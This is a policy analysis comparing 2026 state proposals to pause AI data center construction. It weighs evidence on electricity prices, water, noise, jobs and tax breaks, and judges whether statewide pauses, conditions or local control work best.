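Suppose a company wants to build a new 60 MW data center for AI. It has no permits yet and needs approvals from both the local government and the state. The outcome under each measure, if it were in force, would be:

| Measure | Minimum size | What would happen to the 60 MW project |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan House Bill 5594 | None | No local or state environmental approvals, and no opening, until April 1, 2027 |
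| Vermont S.205 | More than 100 MW | Not covered; it could proceed under existing law |
| Vermont H.727 | 20 MW | No pause; it could apply at once but would have to meet the bill's conditions |
| Maine L.D. 307 | 20 MW | No state or local body could accept its applications until November 1, 2027 |
| New York Executive Order No. 62 | 50 MW | Discretionary state environmental permits on hold until the study is finished; local approvals could continue |

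Only New York's order is in force. Vermont's four-year ban, the longest of these measures, would not have affected the project, but the state's siting bill would have imposed substantial costs. If the annual payment for a 20 MW site was about $6 million, a 60 MW site with the same pattern of use would have owed about $18 million a year.

New York's order would not have covered the company's data center at 40 MW, but Maine's bill and the bill awaiting Governor Hochul's decision would have.

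### Why most bills stalled

Most of the bills never reached a governor. A committee or a chamber's leaders can stop a bill without a vote, as happened to S.205 in Vermont's Senate Finance Committee and, so far, to Michigan's House package.

Short sessions partly explain why some states did not pass a pause. Maryland's legislature meets for 90 days a year and Georgia's for 40 legislative days, and both had adjourned by the time the Rockefeller Institute listed their bills as introduced. But Michigan's legislature meets for most of the year and still did not act, while Maine's passed a pause in a short session. Support from the people who control the agenda seems to have mattered more than time.

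A bill that passed the legislature still needed the governor's support or a two-thirds majority to override a veto, and Maine's bill had neither. In Michigan, Whitmer's opposition gave legislative leaders little reason to spend time on a pause.

Hochul's order needed no committee, vote or waiting period, and it worked through agencies she already directed. Large majorities had voted for the bill, which showed that a pause had political support. The order let her impose one without accepting the bill's rules on rates, renewable energy and labor. Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* describes the order as a step she took instead of acting on the bill.

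Abbott's pause in Texas also relied on existing institutions. A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, already required electricity customers of 75 MW or more to make disclosures and, in some circumstances, cut their use, according to Troutman Pepper Locke. Abbott's directive delayed decisions on grid connections but did not prohibit data centers, as the title of Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026) indicates. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) nevertheless calls the directive a moratorium.

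A pause by executive order requires a governor who wants one. Mills supported a pause in principle but used her own order to create a council. An executive order is also easier to undo than a statute, because a later governor can revoke it, and it may be easier to challenge. Davis Wright Tremaine considers it unsettled whether Hochul had the authority to suspend permit processing and whether she in effect created new regulations without the required procedure. No court is known to have ruled on either point.

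### Federal limits on state pauses

As of early December 2026, no known federal law or executive order barred states from pausing data centers. President Trump's July 2025 order on federal permits did not replace the state and local approvals that these pauses suspend.

In his December 2025 order on state AI rules, President Trump told advisers not to propose overriding state laws on data center infrastructure, except through general permitting reforms. That exception leaves room for Congress to limit state pauses later. The order itself could not limit them, because a president cannot cancel a valid state law without authority from Congress or the Constitution.

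A developer could argue that New York's order violates the US Constitution by taking property without compensation. RCM Hill made a similar argument in Texas. Under *Tahoe-Sierra*, a pause of about a year would be fairly easy to defend, but the order has no fixed end date, which could make it harder to defend if the study runs late.

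## How strong is the case for a statewide pause?

A statewide pause is easiest to justify when large projects are about to lock in the old rules and the state has a deadline for writing new ones. Few of the 2026 bills met both conditions. Some common claims about data centers are also less certain than either side suggests. Studies disagree about whether data centers have raised household electricity bills so far, and most of the jobs the industry counts are outside data centers. No known study has measured whether a pause in one state sends projects to another.

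### Time to write rules

The main argument for a statewide pause is that a data center may operate for decades under the terms it received at the start. If a state expects to adopt better terms next year, ten projects approved now may keep the old terms that long, while a pause would only delay them temporarily. The argument depends on the state writing the new rules.

The local governments of Groton and Mason changed their zoning after pausing, and Hill County replaced its pause with a checklist. On a larger scale, the utility AEP Ohio refused new data center connections until July 2025, according to the AI Now Institute. Ohio regulators approved a special tariff for data centers that month. No comparable evidence exists for a whole state yet, because New York has not finished the study that will end its pause.

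States can also write rules without a pause. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026), who tracks bills for an environmental justice group, counted 47 data center measures that states had adopted in their 2026 legislative sessions by the end of July. Sixteen imposed new regulations, nine cut back incentives and twelve involved data collection or a study. Virginia's legislature received a comprehensive report on the industry in December 2024, and Georgia's auditor studied that state's tax incentive a year later, as Miller told Vermont senators. Both states kept approving projects in the meantime, so any flaws in the old rules still affected new sites.

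A legislature could reduce that problem by applying its new rules to every project that had not started construction when the bill was introduced. Some developers would claim a vested right to the old rules, but many would not have one yet.

The Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, published the best-known argument against relying on pauses. In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Turner Lee and West (2026) argue that a pause works only if governments combine it with data gathering, transparency and collaboration. According to a commentary in Cardinal News, a Virginia news site, a pause can become "the whole plan," calming voters while officials avoid the harder work. Michigan's bills were vulnerable to this criticism because they required no work before April 2027. Maine's bill was less vulnerable because its study was due nine months before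 the pause ended.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects more broadly that a moratorium does not resolve the underlying policy issues. That is true, but supporters want a pause so that lawmakers can resolve them before more projects are approved.

The time needed to write rules seems closer to months than years. Vermont's legislature took H.727 from its first hearing to final passage in about three and a half months. In *Bans and Moratoriums*, the AI Now Institute recommends a pause of at least 180 days so that residents can take part, which is also the longest pause Texas allows a city. A complicated study of the power grid could take a year, but it is hard to see why writing rules would take four years.

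### Electricity bills so far

Studies published in 2026 found that data centers had lowered household electricity rates, raised them slightly or had little effect.

The finding most favorable to the industry comes from Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* Two of the three work at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by utilities. They estimated that each 10 percent increase in a state's data center capacity lowered residential rates by about 0.4 percent between 2015 and 2024. They attribute this to the fixed cost of existing plants and wires, which a large new customer can spread over more electricity.

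Simply comparing states could be misleading, because developers may choose states where they expect electricity to stay cheap. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, something that influences where developers build but should not affect electricity prices in any other way. They chose the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947.

The result depends on the assumption that highways affect electricity prices only through data centers. Highways also attract warehouses, factories and suburbs, all of which use power. The researchers controlled for population and economic output, but those controls may not capture everything. The statistical link between highways and data centers was also somewhat weak (an F statistic of 7.8, against a rule of thumb of 10). A separate test designed for cases where this link is weak still ruled out a price increase.

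A working paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reached the opposite conclusion using utility data from 2010 through 2024. It estimated that data centers raised residential electricity prices by 2.1 percent, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). The estimated increase was 5.6 percent at investor-owned utilities, while customer-owned cooperatives showed no increase.

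Researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania also found that data centers raised power prices. They examined 385 data centers and 42 utilities and estimated what prices would have been without the data centers added from 2020 to 2025. By their estimate, the added centers raised residential prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour, about 4 percent of the total increase over the period, and industrial prices by $5.40 (Nordqvist, 2026, *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*). The increases came with colocation centers, which rent space to other businesses, and the researchers found no discernible increase from the large technology companies' own data centers.

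*Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?* (Tuvel, 2026) answers "mostly not yet." An earlier analysis from the New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) called the evidence for local increases weak, mixed and small. It noted that regulators set residential rates across a utility's whole territory. This makes an effect on one town hard to detect and means that a town cannot protect its residents' bills just by keeping a data center out.

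### Bills if many more data centers open

The forecasts are more worrying than the estimates for past years. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, simulated wholesale electricity markets hour by hour with and without data centers. It found that existing data centers had raised wholesale prices by 2 to 6 percent nationwide. By 2028 the increase could be 20 percent with moderate construction, or 50 percent if developers build everything proposed and run it heavily. In October EconoTimes reported a lower Dallas Fed forecast for 2028 of 12.3 percent in the preferred case. Household bills also include the cost of local wires and other charges, so they would rise by a smaller percentage.

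In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modeled 371 data center projects announced for Texas, totaling 38.9 GW by 2030. They placed each project on a model of the state grid, calculated which power plants and lines it would require, and traced the costs to households. In their main case, residential costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour during the May–October peak season. The increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on the weather year.

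The estimates are easier to compare as the cost of 1,000 kWh, roughly a month's use for many households. The percentages below are converted at 18.31 cents per kWh, the average US residential price in July 2026.

| Estimate | Approximate change per 1,000 kWh |
|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues, average customer, 2019–2024 | $11 less |
| Harvard and Pennsylvania study, 2020–2025 | $1.70 more |
| MIT working paper, 2010–2024 | $4 more |
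| Zhou and colleagues, Texas in 2030 | $16.40 more |

The Texas figure assumes that developers build every announced project, which is unlikely. But past results are also a poor guide to a period of much faster growth. Watten and colleagues caution that supply shortages could reverse the price reductions they found.

### How cost-allocation rules change the answer

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells 1 billion kWh, so each kilowatt-hour carries 10 cents of fixed cost. A data center then buys another 250 million kWh. If the equipment to serve it costs $15 million a year, everyone's share falls:

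$115 million ÷ 1.25 billion kWh = 9.2 cents

If the equipment costs $40 million, everyone's share rises:

$140 million ÷ 1.25 billion kWh = 11.2 cents

A contract that makes the data center pay the whole $40 million keeps other customers at 10 cents. If the data center also contributes to the existing network, as Vermont's H.727 would have required, other customers pay less than 10 cents. In *AI Should Pull Its Own (Electric) Weight*, the environmental group NRDC argues that regulators should set data center tariffs that lower other customers' rates.

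Regulators may find it hard to tell whether such a contract is working. Harvard ELI's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) argues that verifying a utility's claim to have isolated data center costs is "all but impossible," because assigning costs to one customer involves debatable accounting. However, a study by the consulting firm E3 for Virginia's legislature found no evidence that data centers had historically shifted costs to residential customers in the state, the world's largest data center market.

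Even a perfect contract would not keep a data center from raising prices in the wholesale market, where the most expensive power plant needed in a given hour generally sets the price for all the electricity sold. When a data center makes a costlier plant necessary, every buyer pays more, even if the data center pays its own bill in full. In the Texas model, this effect accounted for 68 percent of the 1.64-cent increase for households. New transmission charges accounted for the other 0.52 cents, so if data centers had paid all of those charges, about 1.12 cents of the increase would have remained.

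New power plants reduce this effect. When Zhou and colleagues allowed companies to build gas plants next to the data centers, the increase for households fell to 0.92 cents. This supports the idea, raised in Vermont, that data centers should bring their own new power supply, although the Texas model tested gas plants rather than emission-free sources.

A pause can help with wholesale prices if companies keep building power plants while it lasts. If they don't, the increase just arrives later.

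A statewide pause also does less to hold down electricity bills if the state shares a power market with its neighbors. In PJM, a grid region that covers 13 states, the annual cost of securing enough power supply jumped from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* (2026) attributes nearly two-thirds of that increase to data centers, while E3 attributes about half to growth in all electricity demand. One PJM state could stop every data center within its borders and still pay for those in neighboring states. Vermont is in a similar position in New England. Texas mostly has its own grid, so a statewide pause there would have a much better chance of holding prices down.

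### Water and noise

Data center water use depends so heavily on the cooling system that a general figure says little about a particular site. The International Energy Agency estimates that a 100 MW data center could consume about 530,000 gallons a day, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers* (2026). At that rate, the 5 GW once proposed for Comanche Circle in Hood County would need:

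530,000 gallons × 50 = 26.5 million gallons a day

The residents estimated 1 million gallons a day, and the developer later gave a figure of less than 50,000 for three projects. At either figure, the cooling systems would use far less water than the agency's example. Both figures are predictions that nobody can check against a meter until the site opens.

There is little measured data on how much water data centers use. Texas has no uniform way of tracking the industry's water use, The Texas Tribune reported in February. Most of the data centers the state later surveyed did not respond on time. Some of the better evidence comes from county records. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* that public water systems in US counties withdrew more water after data centers arrived, and that the increase lasted. Those withdrawals include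 water used by new residents and businesses, so they do not measure the data centers' use alone.

The evidence supports requiring meters and public reports, which a state can do without stopping projects. The argument for a pause is stronger where several developers want water from the same aquifer, because the state may not know how much it can safely promise them.

The evidence on noise consists mainly of complaints and lawsuits. For example, people living near a cryptocurrency mine in Hood County blame its noise for their health problems. Complaints can show that a problem exists, but regulators need sound readings at the property line to know how serious it is and whether different fans or a taller wall would solve it. Unlike a pause, a noise limit would also help people who already live beside a data center.

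### How many jobs?

Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told The Texas Tribune that data centers supported more than 363,000 jobs in Texas in 2023 and generated $3.2 billion in state and local tax revenue. The coalition had hired the accounting firm PwC to estimate the industry's contribution. PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2025) combines direct jobs in the industry, indirect jobs at its suppliers, and induced jobs that exist because those workers spend their wages.

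PwC's 2026 edition gives a slightly higher total for Texas in 2023, about 374,000 jobs, and breaks it down. Its figure for direct jobs is much higher than a count based on Census Bureau data that Axios published in *Tech boom brings data center jobs to Texas* (2025).

| What is counted | Texas jobs |
|---|---|
| Direct jobs, 2023 (PwC) | 103,860 |
| Indirect and induced jobs from operations, 2023 (PwC) | 185,430 |
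| Indirect and induced jobs from construction and other capital spending, 2023 (PwC) | 85,030 |
| Data center jobs in Census Bureau data (Axios) | 47,856 |

Even the direct jobs are not all in data centers. The 2025 edition counted every business in an industry category that includes web hosting, data management and technical support, along with part-time and self-employed workers. The two editions also differ in which jobs they count as direct. For 2023, the first edition reported 603,900 direct jobs nationwide and PwC's second edition reported 1,004,780, although the total including indirect and induced jobs was less than 1 percent higher in the second.

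Data centers have few permanent workers. Miller said they typically employ up to 1,500 people during construction and 10 to 20 afterward. Some large sites employ more, as Maine's governor expected the Jay project to do. The Texas Tribune counted 335 operating data centers in Texas. If each employed 100 people, the total would be 33,500, less than a third of PwC's figure for direct jobs.

PwC's method also does not estimate how many of these people would have had other work without the data centers. Brookings researchers Dany Bahar and Greg Wright tried to answer this question by comparing places that got a large data center with places where a developer announced one and then canceled it. This comparison is fairer than most because data center counties were already growing faster than others. They used data on about 1,500 data centers and 52 canceled projects.

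Employment in data processing rose by 56 percent over the first decade. Together with related gains, this amounted to roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Wages did not change, and home prices rose by 2 to 5 percent. The canceled projects used for comparison are a small group, and a project may fail because local conditions have worsened, which would make the data center counties look better.

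For most places, then, a one-year pause would delay many construction jobs and a modest number of permanent ones. The delay matters more to a town like Jay, which lost its paper mill, than to a growing suburb. Research by Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng at Georgia Tech also suggests that whether a community gains depends mainly on its geography.

### Tax revenue and tax breaks

Diorio says data centers generated $3.2 billion in state and local tax revenue in Texas in 2023. That figure probably includes taxes paid by suppliers and by workers spending their wages, as PwC's national tax estimates do. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in April that the state comptroller expects Texas to lose the same amount over two years by exempting data centers from sales tax. That averages $1.6 billion a year, half of the claimed annual revenue.

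Part of the revenue goes to local governments, while the state bears the cost of the exemption, so Texas does not keep half of the money as profit. The forecast is also almost certainly too low. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that by July the comptroller's office had approved 59 more exemptions in 2026 and expected to approve about ten more a month. The Texas Senate Finance Committee noted that the exemption cost only $14.6 million over two years when it was new.

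Texas requires few jobs for its exemption. A smaller qualifying data center must invest $200 million and create 20 jobs, or one job for every $10 million. Virginia requires $150 million and 50 jobs, according to Fortune (2026), or one job for every $3 million. By July, Texas had audited only 20 of its 138 qualifying data centers. Six of those 20 had broken the terms, including at least four that had not created the required jobs.

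Reason Foundation's *Texas' data center tax exemptions are good tax policy* (2026) defends the exemption and points out that its cost has grown along with the number of data centers. Economists often favor exempting business equipment from sales tax because businesses pass the tax on to customers, who may then pay sales tax on top of it. This is a reasonable argument for exempting all businesses' equipment, but a weaker one for an exemption that only large data centers can use.

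The exemption's net cost depends on whether developers would have come without it. Bahar and Wright found that in counties with sites built by the big technology companies, state incentives equaled about 2 percent of construction investment. They concluded that power, land and fiber-optic cable determine where these sites go. In counties with colocation centers, incentives equaled 62 percent of construction investment, so they may matter much more there.

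A legislature worried about lost revenue can repeal the tax exemption, as Texas senators discussed in July, without pausing data center projects.

### Would projects move to another state?

If a pause in New York leads a developer to build in Pennsylvania, New York avoids the noise and water use, but the country has just as many data centers. The evidence that this happens is mostly individual cases. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that moved across the state line after opposition in Memphis, and Hill County's judge said some projects left during his county's pause.

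Research on tax incentives offers indirect evidence. Kay and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gargano and Giacoletti, which found that state incentives meaningfully shift where companies build data centers. Bahar and Wright think incentives matter little for the largest sites. But a pause is a far bigger obstacle than losing a tax break worth 2 percent of the project, so developers who ignore incentives could still leave a state that stopped issuing permits.

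The length of the pause probably matters too. A developer with a rare 1,000 MW grid connection might wait eight months for Michigan to resume approvals, but few would wait four years for Vermont to do so.

To measure displacement, researchers could compare applications in New York and neighboring states before and after July 2026. They would also need to find out what happened to each project the order put on hold, because a developer may apply in several states and build in only one. New York's pause is less than five months old, so even good data could not yet show much.

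### Who should decide?

The AI Now Institute makes the best argument for acting at the state level. *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development* points out that a data center in one city can raise bills across a utility's territory, and that a local pause may push the project into a neighboring area with weaker protections. The same reasoning supports federal over state action. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause large AI data centers nationwide until Congress passed AI safety, labor and environmental laws.

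A statewide pause also overrides communities that want a project. Maine's bill would have stopped a data center that the town of Jay wanted. People who defend local control when a township refuses a data center should find this uncomfortable. Supporters of the pause could reply that Jay would receive the property taxes while customers elsewhere shared the risk of higher electricity prices.

It makes sense for each decision to be made by a level of government that covers the people it affects. Noise, traffic and land use mostly affect neighbors, so a town or county can judge them best. Water use affects everyone who depends on the same river or aquifer. Grid costs and power prices need a state or regional regulator. On this view, a state should set minimum standards for electricity and water and let communities decide whether to accept a project that meets them.

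Some proposals combine state and local action. Pennsylvania's House Bill 2533 would impose a three-year statewide pause and authorize municipalities to prohibit data centers, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government. St. Lawrence County, New York, passed a resolution affirming local authority and urged its towns to consider their own pauses.

### What the polls asked

Most Americans do not want an AI data center nearby. In early March 2026, Gallup found that seven in ten respondents opposed building AI data centers in their area, and 48 percent of all respondents were strongly opposed, according to the Washington Examiner. A Quinnipiac poll the same month found that 65 percent opposed building one in their community, The Texas Tribune reported.

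Both questions were about a nearby site, not about whether a state should stop approving data centers everywhere, including in towns that want them. Someone who opposes a nearby data center could support a statewide pause, strict conditions or only a local right to refuse.

Studies of past electricity prices suggest that data centers were a small part of the increase in most places, but more people now blame them for it. The share who did so in Heatmap Pro's polls rose from 28 percent in summer 2025 to 53 percent a year later, according to *Rising Electricity Rates* (2026). Pew Research Center found that 43 percent blamed them for higher home energy costs. Correcting this belief might not change many minds about local projects, because opponents also care about water, the environment and the character of their communities, as Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don't raise rates* (2026)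 points out.

### Comparing the three approaches

The best argument for a statewide pause is that it would give communities more bargaining power. Developers often choose sites in secret, and local officials rush to negotiate power, permits and incentives for fear of losing the project, according to Brookings' *Turning the data center boom into long-term local prosperity*. A township that asks for too much can lose the project to another township. If the whole state pauses, developers can't play its communities against each other, and lawmakers can set new terms before the next group of projects is committed to the old ones. The pause loses most of this advantage unless it is short, starts quickly and requires work to be done while it lasts.

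Conditions on data centers address the harm directly. A data center that uses little water, pays for its grid connection and brings new power supply causes much less trouble than one that does none of this, but a pause treats both the same. Conditions also last as long as the data center does. Their weakness is that somebody has to write and enforce them well. Robin Millican, an author of Columbia University's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, wrote that lower rates from growing demand are "not automatic" and depend on supply, cost allocation and tariff design. A badly designed contract could leave other customers paying for a data center for 20 years.

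There are better reasons to limit local pauses than the industry's convenience. A county with no engineers will struggle to judge how a gigawatt project would affect the grid, and it may spend public money defending a pause it had no power to adopt. One set of rules would also let grid operators plan for projects that are likely to be built. But the state has to set those rules. If it takes away local pauses without setting standards on noise, water or distance from homes, it leaves people on unincorporated land with almost no protection.

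For most states, conditions on data centers are the best starting point, because they can address nearly every documented harm and still allow projects that communities want. Adding a pause of six months to a year also makes sense when many applications are pending and a specific set of rules is nearly ready. Vermont had no large projects pending, so it could write conditions without a pause. Michigan had large projects pending, but its pause bills didn't require any rules. The case for a pause was strongest in Texas, where requests for power far exceeded the grid's record demand and new data centers could raise prices across a market the state largely controls.
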